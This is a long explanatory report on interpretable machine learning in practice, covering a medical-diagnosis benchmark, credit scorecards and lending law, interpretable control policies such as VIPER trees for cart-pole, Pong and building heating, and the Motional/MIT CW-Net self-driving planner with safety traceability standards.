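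The benchmark leaves out much of what makes diagnosis hard in a hospital. In the exercises, a language model answers questions from a completed file, but real patients forget symptoms, contradict themselves or cannot speak, and staff misread scans and mislabel samples. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) notes that no real consultation took place. The physicians worked alone, though in a hospital they could have called a specialist, and EconoTimes points out that Microsoft did not test specialist teams. The costs are estimates, and the study did not measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients.

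The choice of cases also matters, because journals publish puzzles with unusual answers, and a system that readily flags rare diseases will do well on them. Suppose one in 100 patients at a clinic has a certain rare disease, and a system flags it in 83 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who don't. Among 10,000 patients, it would find 83 true cases and raise 495 false alarms, so about six in seven of its flags would be wrong. MAI-DxO still led by 33 points on the emergency cases, which are more typical, and this partly answers the objection.

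Microsoft plans a prospective study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians reach independently. The study should show how the system handles real patients' answers. Testing whether its advice improves patients' health would require a further trial in which doctors act on it.

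## What has happened when interpretable models were used in lending and banking?

Lenders have used points tables to make credit decisions for decades, so lending is one of the oldest routine uses of an interpretable model. But lenders publish much less about their results than hospitals do. Most of the public evidence comes from archived loan data and from the rules on what lenders must tell applicants they reject.

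### The credit scorecard

A credit scorecard is a scoring system in which a high total means a low risk. To build one, a developer divides each input into bands, a step called binning, and fits a logistic regression with a separate weight for each band. The developer then multiplies the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and chooses a cut-off below which the lender refuses credit. For 20 points to double the odds of repayment, the constant must be 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9.

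Suppose a scorecard gives 55 points to people who use less than 30 percent of their credit card limit, 40 points for 30 to 59 percent, and 25 points for anything higher. The 30 points between the top and bottom bands mean that the odds of repayment differ by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8. The cut-off is 165 points, where 20 borrowers repay for each one who defaults. Here is one applicant's result on this invented scorecard:

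| Input | Applicant | Points | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayments as a share of income | 40% | 15 | 38 | 42 |
| Card limit in use | 70% | 25 | 36 | 45 |
| Missed payments in two years | One | 20 | 30 | 48 |
| Time in current job | 3 years | 35 | 30 | 33 |
| Age of credit history | 6 years | 40 | 34 | 38 |
| Total | | 135 | 168 | 206 |

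The applicant scores 30 points below the cut-off, so the lender refuses. The applicant's odds of repayment are about 7 to 1, or a 12 percent risk of default, compared with 5 percent for someone at the cut-off.

The lender chooses the reasons for refusal, known as reason codes, by looking at where the applicant lost points. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, accepts two ways of choosing them. The first compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the cut-off, and the largest shortfalls are 23 points for repayments, 11 for card use and 10 for the missed payment. The second compares the applicant with everybody who applied, and the largest shortfalls are 28 points for the missed payment, 27 for repayments and 20 for card use. A lender that gives only two reasons would list repayments and card use under the first method,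 but the missed payment and repayments under the second, although the applicant's score is the same.

Neither ranking shows the applicant how to get accepted. Cutting card use to below 30 percent would add 30 points, exactly enough to reach the cut-off, but the lender does not have to say so. Under the commentary, the lender's letter can list "length of residence" as a reason without explaining that the period was too short.

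A scorecard can also be readable to the lender but opaque to the borrower. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe what the public knows about the scores sold by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Payment history counts for 35 percent, amounts owed for 30, length of credit history for 15, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10 each. The calculation is secret. Borrowers instead get separate comments on their credit records, and these comments can conflict. A borrower may be told that low credit use is good but that having fewer than five accounts looks risky, and cannot tell whether opening another account would help.

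### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO challenged researchers to predict defaults on home-equity credit lines, loans secured on a house, and to explain the predictions. The data covered about 10,000 homeowners, with 23 inputs from credit bureau records. About half had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account, which counted as a default. FICO expected entrants to train a black box and then explain it, but a team from Duke University and elsewhere, including Chen and Rudin, submitted a model that was readable throughout.

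The model sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history. Each group k has a small additive model that produces its own probability of default, rₖ. A second layer combines these probabilities:

risk of default = σ(b + Σ αₖrₖ), with every αₖ ≥ 0,

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. A user can see that late payments alone would suggest a high risk, then check how much that group adds to the final figure.

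Many of the curves can only rise or only fall. One input is an outside agency's risk estimate, where higher values mean lower risk. The model starts at −1.094 for anyone who has an estimate, then adds 0.768 if the estimate is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 if it is below 71 and another 0.782 if it is below 64. An estimate of 73 gives a total of 0.269, and an estimate of 33 gives 1.799. Training prevents the four added amounts from being negative, so a higher estimate can never raise the predicted risk.

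| Model | AUC, original inputs | AUC, binned inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | – | 0.806 |
| Additive model with one layer | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network with two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

With binned inputs, every model here except the random forest is effectively tied, since scores varied by about 0.025 between test sets. The Duke model's second layer organises the explanation but hardly changes the model's accuracy. The opaque models may not have reached their best possible scores. Boosted trees choose their own thresholds, so binning should help them little, yet XGBoost gained 0.018 from it, which suggests that better tuning could have improved it.

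The contest revealed little about the quality of the explanations. The organisers' judges saw partial explanations for four borrowers and tried to predict each model's output. They could not use the Duke team's interactive display or check whether any explanation matched its model. FICO ranked the Duke entry first in a separate evaluation, using criteria it did not disclose to the team. The entry's explanations still had flaws. For a borrower with a predicted risk of 95.2 percent, two of the four main factors repeated the same reason, an average account age of "48 months or less" and of "69 months or less".

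The tie doesn't settle what would happen on larger lending data either. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original entry, points out that most algorithms perform about equally well on data like these, where the two outcomes are balanced and every input already has a clear meaning. A large lender may have millions of records, hundreds of inputs and only a few defaults per hundred loans, which could give a complex model more patterns to use. Additive models and boosted trees performed almost equally well on credit card default, which is some evidence that the result extends beyond home equity. The Duke model also depends on the outside risk estimate, which already combines several risk markers. Users can see how much the estimate adds to the prediction, but not how the agency calculated it.

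### Constraining newer models

A lender that wants more flexibility than a scorecard allows can restrict a newer model so that its reasons are usable. The most common restriction is a monotonic curve, like the one for the outside estimate. Without it, chance patterns in the data can produce absurd advice. If the few borrowers with four missed payments happened to repay, an unconstrained curve would show lower risk there, and someone refused with three missed payments could improve their score by missing another. Chen and colleagues say such a model might also break fair lending rules. The restriction did not hurt performance on the FICO data, where their restricted one-layer model did slightly better than unrestricted logistic regression.

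Developers can also limit how many inputs a model combines, as explainable boosting machines do by using only single inputs and pairs.

Neural networks need restrictions on their hidden units, the intermediate values between input and output. In an additive index model, an approach that the American bank Wells Fargo has described, each hidden unit takes one weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through its own curve:

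log-odds of default = b + Σ gₖ(wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂ + …).

If there are few units and most weights are zero, a reader can plot every curve. One unit might combine 0.7 × card use with 0.3 × repayments, and its curve would show the effect of general debt pressure. Developers can fix the direction of an effect by restricting signs. For example, if missed payments have a weight of zero or more in every unit and no curve falls, another missed payment can't lower the predicted risk.

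The credit bureau Equifax sells NeuroDecision, a proprietary technology for explainable neural networks. Chen's team found that Wells Fargo's model, as published, did not seem to include monotonic constraints, and that both companies kept their models secret. Their paper gives no approval or default rates from live lending for either company. The important measure is how many applicants each model can approve at the same default rate. If an opaque model could approve 62 percent of applicants at that default rate and a constrained one 60 percent, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would turn away 2,000 more people to have an interpretable model.

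### Watching an opaque model from the inside

Some banks are exploring the opposite approach of keeping the opaque model and monitoring its internal workings. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interview two quantitative analysts at Barclays about a method that uses mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network. Such monitoring generally looks for internal signals that a person can name. For example, a bank could train a probe to detect when a language model represents an applicant's nationality, and raise an alarm if that happens while the model is summarising a loan file.

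An alarm of this kind does not prove that nationality affected the summary. To establish that, someone would have to remove the signal and see whether the text changed. Monitoring also doesn't produce the list of factors that a refusal letter must include, so it is better suited to language models that do supporting work than to models that decide who gets credit.

### What the rules require in late 2026

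American and European law both require lenders to give an adequate explanation, but neither requires them to use an interpretable model. An adequate explanation is easier to produce from a model that people can read.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the regulation's text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. CFPB commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If an applicant lost points because of a car's age, the lender must say so, even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear. Lenders don't have to give a set number of reasons, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

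A scorecard meets these requirements through simple subtraction. With an opaque model, the lender must trust a post-hoc method to identify the right factors, and an error would make the letter inaccurate. The CFPB used to stress this point. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) quotes Rohit Chopra, the agency's director in 2022, as saying that the right to an explanation "is not diminished simply because a company uses a complex algorithm". On 12 May 2025, the agency withdrew its 2022 circular on complex algorithms and a later one on refusal notices (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders must still give reasons for refusal. The latest amendments to the regulation took effect on 21 July 2026, and the main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims, discouraging applicants and special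 credit programmes rather than reasons for refusal.

*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers the data behind a refusal, and let them correct errors. This would help someone whose file contains a mistake, but a bank can show the data without showing how the model used it.

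Bank supervisors also issue guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 version on 17 April. It says that risk increases with a model's complexity and mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check a model's design, alongside comparison with other models. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and announced a coming request for information on how banks use AI.

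The leading case in the European Union began when a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the company had reached its assessment. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but the company need not describe every step of the calculation. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), lenders can in practice disclose the main factors while keeping source code and exact parameters secret.

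The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the duties for such systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. A system must be transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output, but the Act does not prescribe a method. These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for credit scoring and other standalone high-risk systems. The delay gives standards bodies time to set out how companies can comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

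### Gaming and copying

Publishing a scorecard would tell applicants how to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues reply that this is harmless if the scorecard is well built, because whatever raises the score should also lower the risk. Permanently paying off debt does both, but the applicant in the example could borrow $2,000 from a relative, pay down the card the day before the lender checks it, and return the money a week later. The score would reach the cut-off while the person's finances stayed the same. The argument therefore holds only for inputs that people cannot change without changing their actual risk, and few inputs fully meet that standard.

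Competitors could also copy the model by submitting many invented applications, recording the answers and training their own model on them. Explanations speed this up because each one reveals the outcome for a whole group of people. Zhong and colleagues worry that lenders will keep using black boxes for this reason, and propose a method called Faithful Defense that gives each applicant a true but narrow explanation.

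The method works on models made of if-then rules, and the team shows how to convert additive models with stepped curves into that form. Suppose one rule refuses anyone who uses at least 60 percent of their card limit and has missed a payment, and that 900 of 10,000 past applicants match it. The refused applicant also rents, has been in the same job for less than four years and has a credit history of under seven years. The lender adds these facts to the explanation, and only 60 past applicants match all five conditions. A competitor learns how the model treats those 60 people instead of all 900. Formally, the method chooses the extra conditions that minimise

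number of past applicants who match the explanation,

with a limit on how many it may add. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but a greedy search usually takes less than a tenth of a second.

Zhong's team tested the method on three credit datasets, including FICO's, with up to three added conditions and an attacker who could submit 2,000 queries. On the FICO and German datasets, attackers given these explanations usually copied the model less accurately than when the lender revealed the matching rule. In some cases they did little better than with no explanation. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset. Everyone who matched one of these explanations would have been refused, whereas rules from LIME, a popular post-hoc method, also matched 19.8 percent of the FICO applicants whom the model would have accepted. No method offers complete protection, since a competitor with enough queries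 can copy a model from its decisions alone. In lending, though, 2,000 queries would mean 2,000 fake loan applications, which is much harder than querying a website.

Faithful Defense can mislead applicants. The renter might conclude that buying a home or waiting a year would help, but the model would still refuse them. The explanation is true of everyone who matches it, but it is not faithful in the usual sense. Zhong and colleagues answer that the lender could split its rule into an equivalent pair, one for people who match the extra conditions and one for everyone else, so that the explanation quotes a rule exactly. A regulator might still object, because American lenders must give reasons that relate to factors they actually scored, and renting would appear in the rules without changing any decision. American lenders can protect a scorecard more simply by naming "card limit in use" and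 "missed payments" without thresholds, which reveals little to a competitor but also gives the applicant less to act on.

### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

Lenders find out whether someone repays only if they lend to that person. Suppose 1,000 people with a recent missed payment apply, and loan officers accept the 200 who can show large savings, which the database doesn't record. Ten of the 200 default, so the recorded default rate is 5 percent. If 160 of the other 800 would have defaulted, the true rate for all 1,000 is 17 percent. A model trained on the accepted loans would greatly underestimate the risk associated with a missed payment, much as the pneumonia model underestimated the risk associated with asthma.

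A readable model helps an expert notice the problem, because the curve for missed payments looks too flat. A monotonic constraint would stop the curve from sloping the wrong way. But neither the model nor the constraint can determine how high the curve should be. From the records alone, the default rate among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 1 percent, if all the rejected people would have repaid, to 81 percent, if none would have.

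Lenders can estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid in several ways, each with a drawback. They can lend to a random sample of people they would normally refuse. With 400 such loans and a true default rate of 20 percent, they would learn the rate to within about four percentage points, but about 80 of the loans would default. They can check credit records to see how rejected applicants managed loans from other lenders, though those lenders probably picked the safer applicants. Or they can assign rejected applicants the outcomes predicted by the existing model, which adds no new information about them.

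The gap also affects comparisons between models. FICO's data include only people who had opened an account, so the finding that the Duke model performed as well as opaque models applies only to borrowers whom a lender had already accepted. A silent trial would not fill the gap either. It would show which additional people a new model would accept, but not whether they would have repaid, because the old model would still be refusing them.

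## Can interpretable policies run physical systems?

When a model controls a physical system, each action changes the conditions for the next one, whereas a lender's decision about one applicant has little effect on the next application. The model, called a policy, selects each action based on the system's state, a list of measurements such as position and speed.

Errors build up because each state depends on earlier actions. If a policy copied from a good controller picks the wrong action in 1 percent of steps, it has an 87 percent chance of making at least one mistake in a 200-step run. That mistake can lead to a state the good controller would never have reached. The copied policy has no training examples from that state, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

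A controller also has limited time to make each decision. A thermostat may have 15 minutes between decisions, but a machine that balances a pole may have 20 milliseconds. Nobody can review decisions at that speed, so people have to check the policy before it runs.

### Copying an opaque policy into a tree

Developers usually train opaque policies by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that copies such a network (the teacher) into a decision tree:

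1. Run the teacher and record each state it reaches and the action it takes there.
2. Draw a training set from these records, favouring states in which a mistake would be costly.
3. Fit a tree to the training set with a standard greedy algorithm.
4. Let the tree control the system and record the states it reaches, including those its own mistakes lead to.
5. Add the action the teacher would take in each new state, then return to step 2.

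After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the tree that performed best. The weight of a state s in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total future reward if the teacher stays in control. Q(s, a) is the total if the system takes action a now and the teacher takes over afterwards, and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose the teacher expects a reward of 150 in two states. In one, the worst action would reduce this to 20, and in the other to 148. The weights are 130 and 2, so the first state is 65 times as likely to enter the training set.

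Bastani and colleagues use an invented corridor with a prize at each end to show why counting a copied policy's mistakes is not enough to judge it. The teacher gets the better prize by going left and then turning at one particular spot. A copy that always goes left differs from the teacher only at that spot but earns nothing, while one that always goes right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing with the teacher almost everywhere.

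The weights also make the trees much smaller. For a perfect score on the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves), while an earlier method without the weights needed 7,967. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several policies that act at the same time.

### A tree that balances a pole

In cart-pole, a standard small control problem, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. Bastani's team found that a decision tree with three nodes (one test and two actions) could match the neural network's perfect score.

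As an invented example, a tree of that size could push the cart right if the pole is turning right, and push it left otherwise. The table shows what happens when this tree controls a 1-kilogram cart with pushes of 10 newtons. Angles are in radians, and positive numbers mean "to the right".

| Time | Angle | Turning speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | 0.030 | +0.10 | Push right |
| 0.02 s | 0.032 | −0.18 | Push left |
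| 0.04 s | 0.028 | +0.12 | Push right |
| 0.06 s | 0.031 | −0.16 | Push left |
| 0.08 s | 0.027 | +0.14 | Push right |

A push to the right moves the bottom of the pole under its top and changes the pole's turning speed by about 0.3 to the left. This keeps the pole within two degrees of upright.

The tree fails if it tests the angle instead, though that test seems just as sensible. If the pole starts at rest at an angle of 0.03, this version pushes right four times in a row. The pole then passes upright at a speed of 1.1 and swings out to 0.06 on the left, then to 0.14 on the right.

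A reader can also find a weakness in the first tree without running it. The tree never tests the cart's position, and holding up a pole that leans right takes slightly more pushing to the right than to the left. The cart will therefore speed up until it reaches the end of its track.

### Learning a readable policy directly

Developers can also train a tree, a program or a formula without a teacher. Trees are awkward to train this way because gradient methods need small changes in a setting to cause small changes in the output, but moving a tree's threshold slightly usually changes nothing and occasionally flips an action.

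A differentiable tree avoids this by following both branches and blending their results. The "yes" branch has a weight of

1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − t))),

where x is the input, t is the threshold and k sets how sharp the test is. With k at 20 and an input 0.1 above the threshold, the "yes" branch gets 88 percent of the weight. After training, the developer can turn each blend into an ordinary yes-or-no test. This makes the tree readable but can change its behaviour, so the final version needs its own tests. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) applies this kind of tree to heat pumps.

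Training interpretable policies directly has often worked less well than training them to copy another policy. Bastani's team tried fitted Q iteration, an older direct method that repeatedly refits a decision tree to the latest estimates of future reward. After 200,000 practice runs on cart-pole, the tree scored 104 out of 200.

The argument for learning a tree directly is that trees copied from a teacher can become too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person cannot work through the deep trees VIPER produces, even though each decision follows explicit rules. The paper also notes that some methods that need no teacher instead require designers to supply carefully chosen building blocks for the policy.

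### What a small policy makes provable

A tree divides all possible states into boxes, one for each leaf, and does the same thing throughout each box. Software can therefore analyze a whole box at once instead of testing sample states.

Bastani and colleagues used this to check a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle guards the bottom edge of the screen against a bouncing ball. The ball moves in straight lines, so within each box the next state is a linear function of the current one. They wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so the round trip takes at most 2 × 20 / 1 = 40 steps. If the ball always returns, the same argument applies to every later trip, so the policy never loses.

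A program called Z3 searched for a starting state that would break this rule. The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a failure in which the ball started near the side of the screen and the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers could fix this either by adding one test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that region or by making the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses.

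The original network did not fail from that starting position. However, the team had no way of knowing whether it failed from others.

For cart-pole, Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that a three-node tree keeps the pole up. The proof covers only ten steps, or a fifth of a second at the rate in the table above. It also uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

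A stronger property is stability, which means the system eventually settles at its goal. Engineers prove it with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and always decreasing until the system gets there. Neither the first cart-pole tree nor its teacher was stable, despite their perfect scores, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole from falling. The team therefore copied a different teacher, a classical controller with a stability guarantee, into a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf. Software took 3.9 seconds to prove that the new tree is stable when all four measurements start within 0.03 of the goal. This proof also uses approximate equations of motion, though they are closer to the true ones than those in the earlier proof.

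### Why proofs become harder

The number of possible histories grows quickly. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so 40 successive decisions could follow up to 16^40, or about 10^48, sequences of leaves. Z3 can rule out most of these together, but larger trees and longer periods leave more to check. Extra measurements also add work. Dividing each of four measurements into 20 intervals gives 160,000 combinations, while 20 measurements give about 10^26.

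Learned perception causes a different problem. The Pong trees receive the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers, not as images. If a neural network extracts those numbers from camera images, a proof about the tree holds only as long as the network extracts them correctly.

Developers can at least calculate how much error the tree tolerates. For five states of the full Pong game, Bastani's team computed how far every input could shift without changing the tree's action. The tolerances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took under three seconds to compute. The same calculation for a neural network took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth. But a tolerance of 0.5 is useful only if developers can also show that the camera's error stays below that.

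A proof requires a model of the system under control. Bastani's team could not prove that the 769-node tree always wins the full Pong game because it had no model of the game. Engineers have models of real machines, but machines wear out, and a proof based on a motor that pushes with 10 newtons doesn't apply once the motor pushes with only 8. Engineers can instead prove a property for every force between 8 and 12 newtons, but then each action leads to a range of possible states, and the range usually widens with every step.

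### Harder tasks in simulation

Readable policies can perform well on some larger tasks, but the trees grow to thousands of nodes. All the results in this table come from simulations or games. The first four rows give scores, and the last two give the energy saved in a month compared with a building's standard controller.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree | Opaque policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
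| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Full Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Two-legged running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Heating, Pittsburgh | 1,199 | 149.6 kWh | 129.6 kWh |
| Heating, Tucson | 3,291 | 71.8 kWh | 32.5 kWh |

The heating results come from *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024), which simulated a five-zone building for one January each in Pittsburgh and Tucson. The abstract reports 68.4 percent more energy savings than the best earlier method, which is roughly the average of a 15 percent gain in Pittsburgh and a 121 percent gain in Tucson. Adding up the savings from both cities gives a gain of 37 percent.

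The teacher used a learned model of how the building warms and cools. At each decision, it tried 1,000 random sequences of thermostat settings on the model and applied the first setting from the best sequence. Because the sequences were random, the teacher could choose either 15 °C or 22 °C under identical conditions, each with a probability above 10 percent. An and colleagues ran the teacher many times in each state and trained the tree on its most common choice. This removed the random variation, which may be why the tree outperformed opaque controllers.

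Covering all combinations of weather and occupancy would have taken about 444 hours of computing, even on a coarse grid. The team instead sampled past weather records and added small random changes. The tree reached its best performance with only about 100 states, which took 28 minutes to label.

A program then checked the finished tree against two rules. The thermostat setting must be above the current temperature when a room is too cold and below the current temperature when it is too warm. The program worked out which states lead to each leaf and compared them with the leaf's setting. The Pittsburgh tree followed both rules. In the Tucson tree, 88 leaves broke the rule for cold rooms, and the program changed their settings to the middle of the comfort range.

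The 100 percent guarantee that An and colleagues claim covers only the setting, so a room with an open window or a weak heater can still stay cold. For rooms that are already comfortable, the team could only estimate safety by sampling. In about 95 percent of cases, the learned model predicted that the room would stay comfortable for the next 15 minutes. If each 15-minute step carried an independent 5 percent risk, a room would stay comfortable for five hours only 36 percent of the time.

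The Tucson tree has 1,646 leaves, so the objection to VIPER's trees applies here too. Its structure is useful mainly because a program can check and repair it. The tree takes 0.19 milliseconds per decision, compared with 326 milliseconds for the best earlier controller. Since decisions are 15 minutes apart, this speed matters mainly because it lets the tree run on cheaper hardware.

### The Motional and MIT driving system

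Driving is harder still, because nobody can list every situation in advance. Motional, a self-driving car company whose newer planners are neural networks, says it moved away from hand-written driving rules partly because rules conflict and interact unexpectedly, which makes them hard to debug.

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, added readable concepts to one of these planners. The team, from Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls the system CW-Net. The original planner chooses a path in three steps:

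1. It generates 146 possible paths for the car.
2. A network combines each path with a summary of the scene and turns the result into a list of numbers.
3. A final layer scores how closely each path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

CW-Net replaces the planner's final layer with two parts and leaves the rest unchanged. A classifier turns the list of numbers for each path into eight or ten concept scores, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new final layer then scores the path using only those concept scores. The team trained the new parts to match labelled concepts and to choose the same paths as the original planner.

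In this design, the explanation is part of the decision, as in a concept bottleneck. Kenny's team also built a version whose explanations are post-hoc, because the classifier runs beside the original final layer and doesn't influence the path. The team used this version in one of its three track tests.

In simulation, CW-Net drove about as well as the original planner, with less than 1 percent difference on every measure. But in Kenny's tests on held-out data, it identified concepts with an average accuracy of 54 percent and an average precision of 23 percent, which means that most detections were wrong. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* nevertheless says that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in many settings.

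One harmless reason the system drives well despite poor concepts is that some concepts, such as turning left or stopping, describe the car's own motion, so their scores carry information about its path. But concept leakage could also contribute, in which case the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" would not mean quite what a driver thinks it means.

### What happened on the track

The hardware tests took place on a private track, with a safety driver ready to take over. In one test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. CW-Net's display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. The car still stopped in the same place after the team removed the cone, so the cone was not necessary for the stop. A more direct test of the explanation would be to set the concept's score to zero and check whether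 the planner chose a path that kept the car moving.

In another test, the car stopped repeatedly near a passenger pick-up zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". After the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, that score fell and the car drove on. This test used the post-hoc version, so it shows that the explanation was useful but not that the concept caused the stop.

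The most important finding was that the planner could not receive any information about cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit one during testing. The car stopped safely every time because a separate emergency system intervened, so the planner would have seemed safe to anyone judging it by the car's behaviour. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent. The driver noticed this and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds, before the team discovered the cause.

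Tomov (2026) explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that Motional used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps. On public roads in Las Vegas, CW-Net ran in the background while a human drove, so it has controlled a real car only on a closed track.

Kenny's team used the Las Vegas recordings in an online experiment with 99 people. Some saw the concepts and others saw the car's speed and steering. When the car behaved surprisingly, people who saw the concepts were better at saying what it had detected (by 1.29 standard deviations), why it had acted (1.00) and what it would do next (0.61). When the car behaved normally, they were worse at explaining its actions, by 0.51 standard deviations. The team treats that result as non-significant after correcting for multiple tests, but the drop is nearly as large as the smallest improvement and should be checked in a larger study.

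Nobody has shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept and says drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A driver who has to brake within a second may not have that time.

### Certification and traceability

Developers of safety-critical software have to show why each part of it exists. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe how two standards handle this, DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Developers write general requirements, refine them until a programmer could write the code without further information, and link each piece of code to the requirement it fulfils. The link can be as simple as a requirement's number in a comment above the code. Tests link back to requirements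 too. For a heating controller, the chain might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| High-level requirement | Keep occupied rooms between 20 and 23.5 °C |
| Low-level requirement | If a room is below 20 °C, set the thermostat above its current temperature |
| Code | A function that compares the temperature with 20 and chooses the setting |
| Test | With the room at 18 °C, the setting must be above 18 |

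The links work in both directions. They can reveal code that no requirement calls for and that may do something nobody wanted, as well as requirements that the developers probably forgot to implement.

Neural networks fit this scheme badly because the low-level requirements are missing. Engineers use a network to recognise pedestrians because they cannot break the task into instructions precise enough to program themselves. The code that runs the network is short and ordinary, but the network's behaviour comes from millions of weights, none of which has its own requirement. Testing also differs, because nobody expects a network to pass every test.

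In 2018, Aravantinos and Diehl concluded that these standards kept developers from using machine learning in the most safety-critical functions. They proposed replacing the low-level requirements with the training data, the network's design and the training settings, which together determine the result. To link the data to requirements, developers would divide a broad requirement such as "recognise obstacles in urban areas" into situations such as roundabouts and one-way streets. They would then assign each training image to a situation and look for situations with too few images. This method records why each image is in the training set, but it doesn't explain what any weight does.

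A readable policy closes part of the gap. In the heating trees, a developer can link the rule for cold rooms to every leaf it governs, prove that each leaf satisfies it and record the 88 corrections. But the rule requires only that the setting be above the current temperature. If a leaf sets the temperature to 22 °C when the wind is below 3.1 metres per second and 21 °C otherwise, no requirement explains the threshold or the difference. The developer could write the leaf's contents down as a new requirement, which the code would match, but someone would still have to justify it. Justifying such requirements is manageable for a tree with three nodes but a huge task for one with 1,646 leaves.

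Driving adds the problem of perception. CW-Net links a decision to the concept "close to cyclist", but an opaque network computes the score for that concept, so a requirement cannot be traced all the way to code. Even so, traceability could have caught the fault on the test track much earlier. A developer who tried to link the requirement "stop for cyclists" to the planner would have found that the planner had no input for cyclists.
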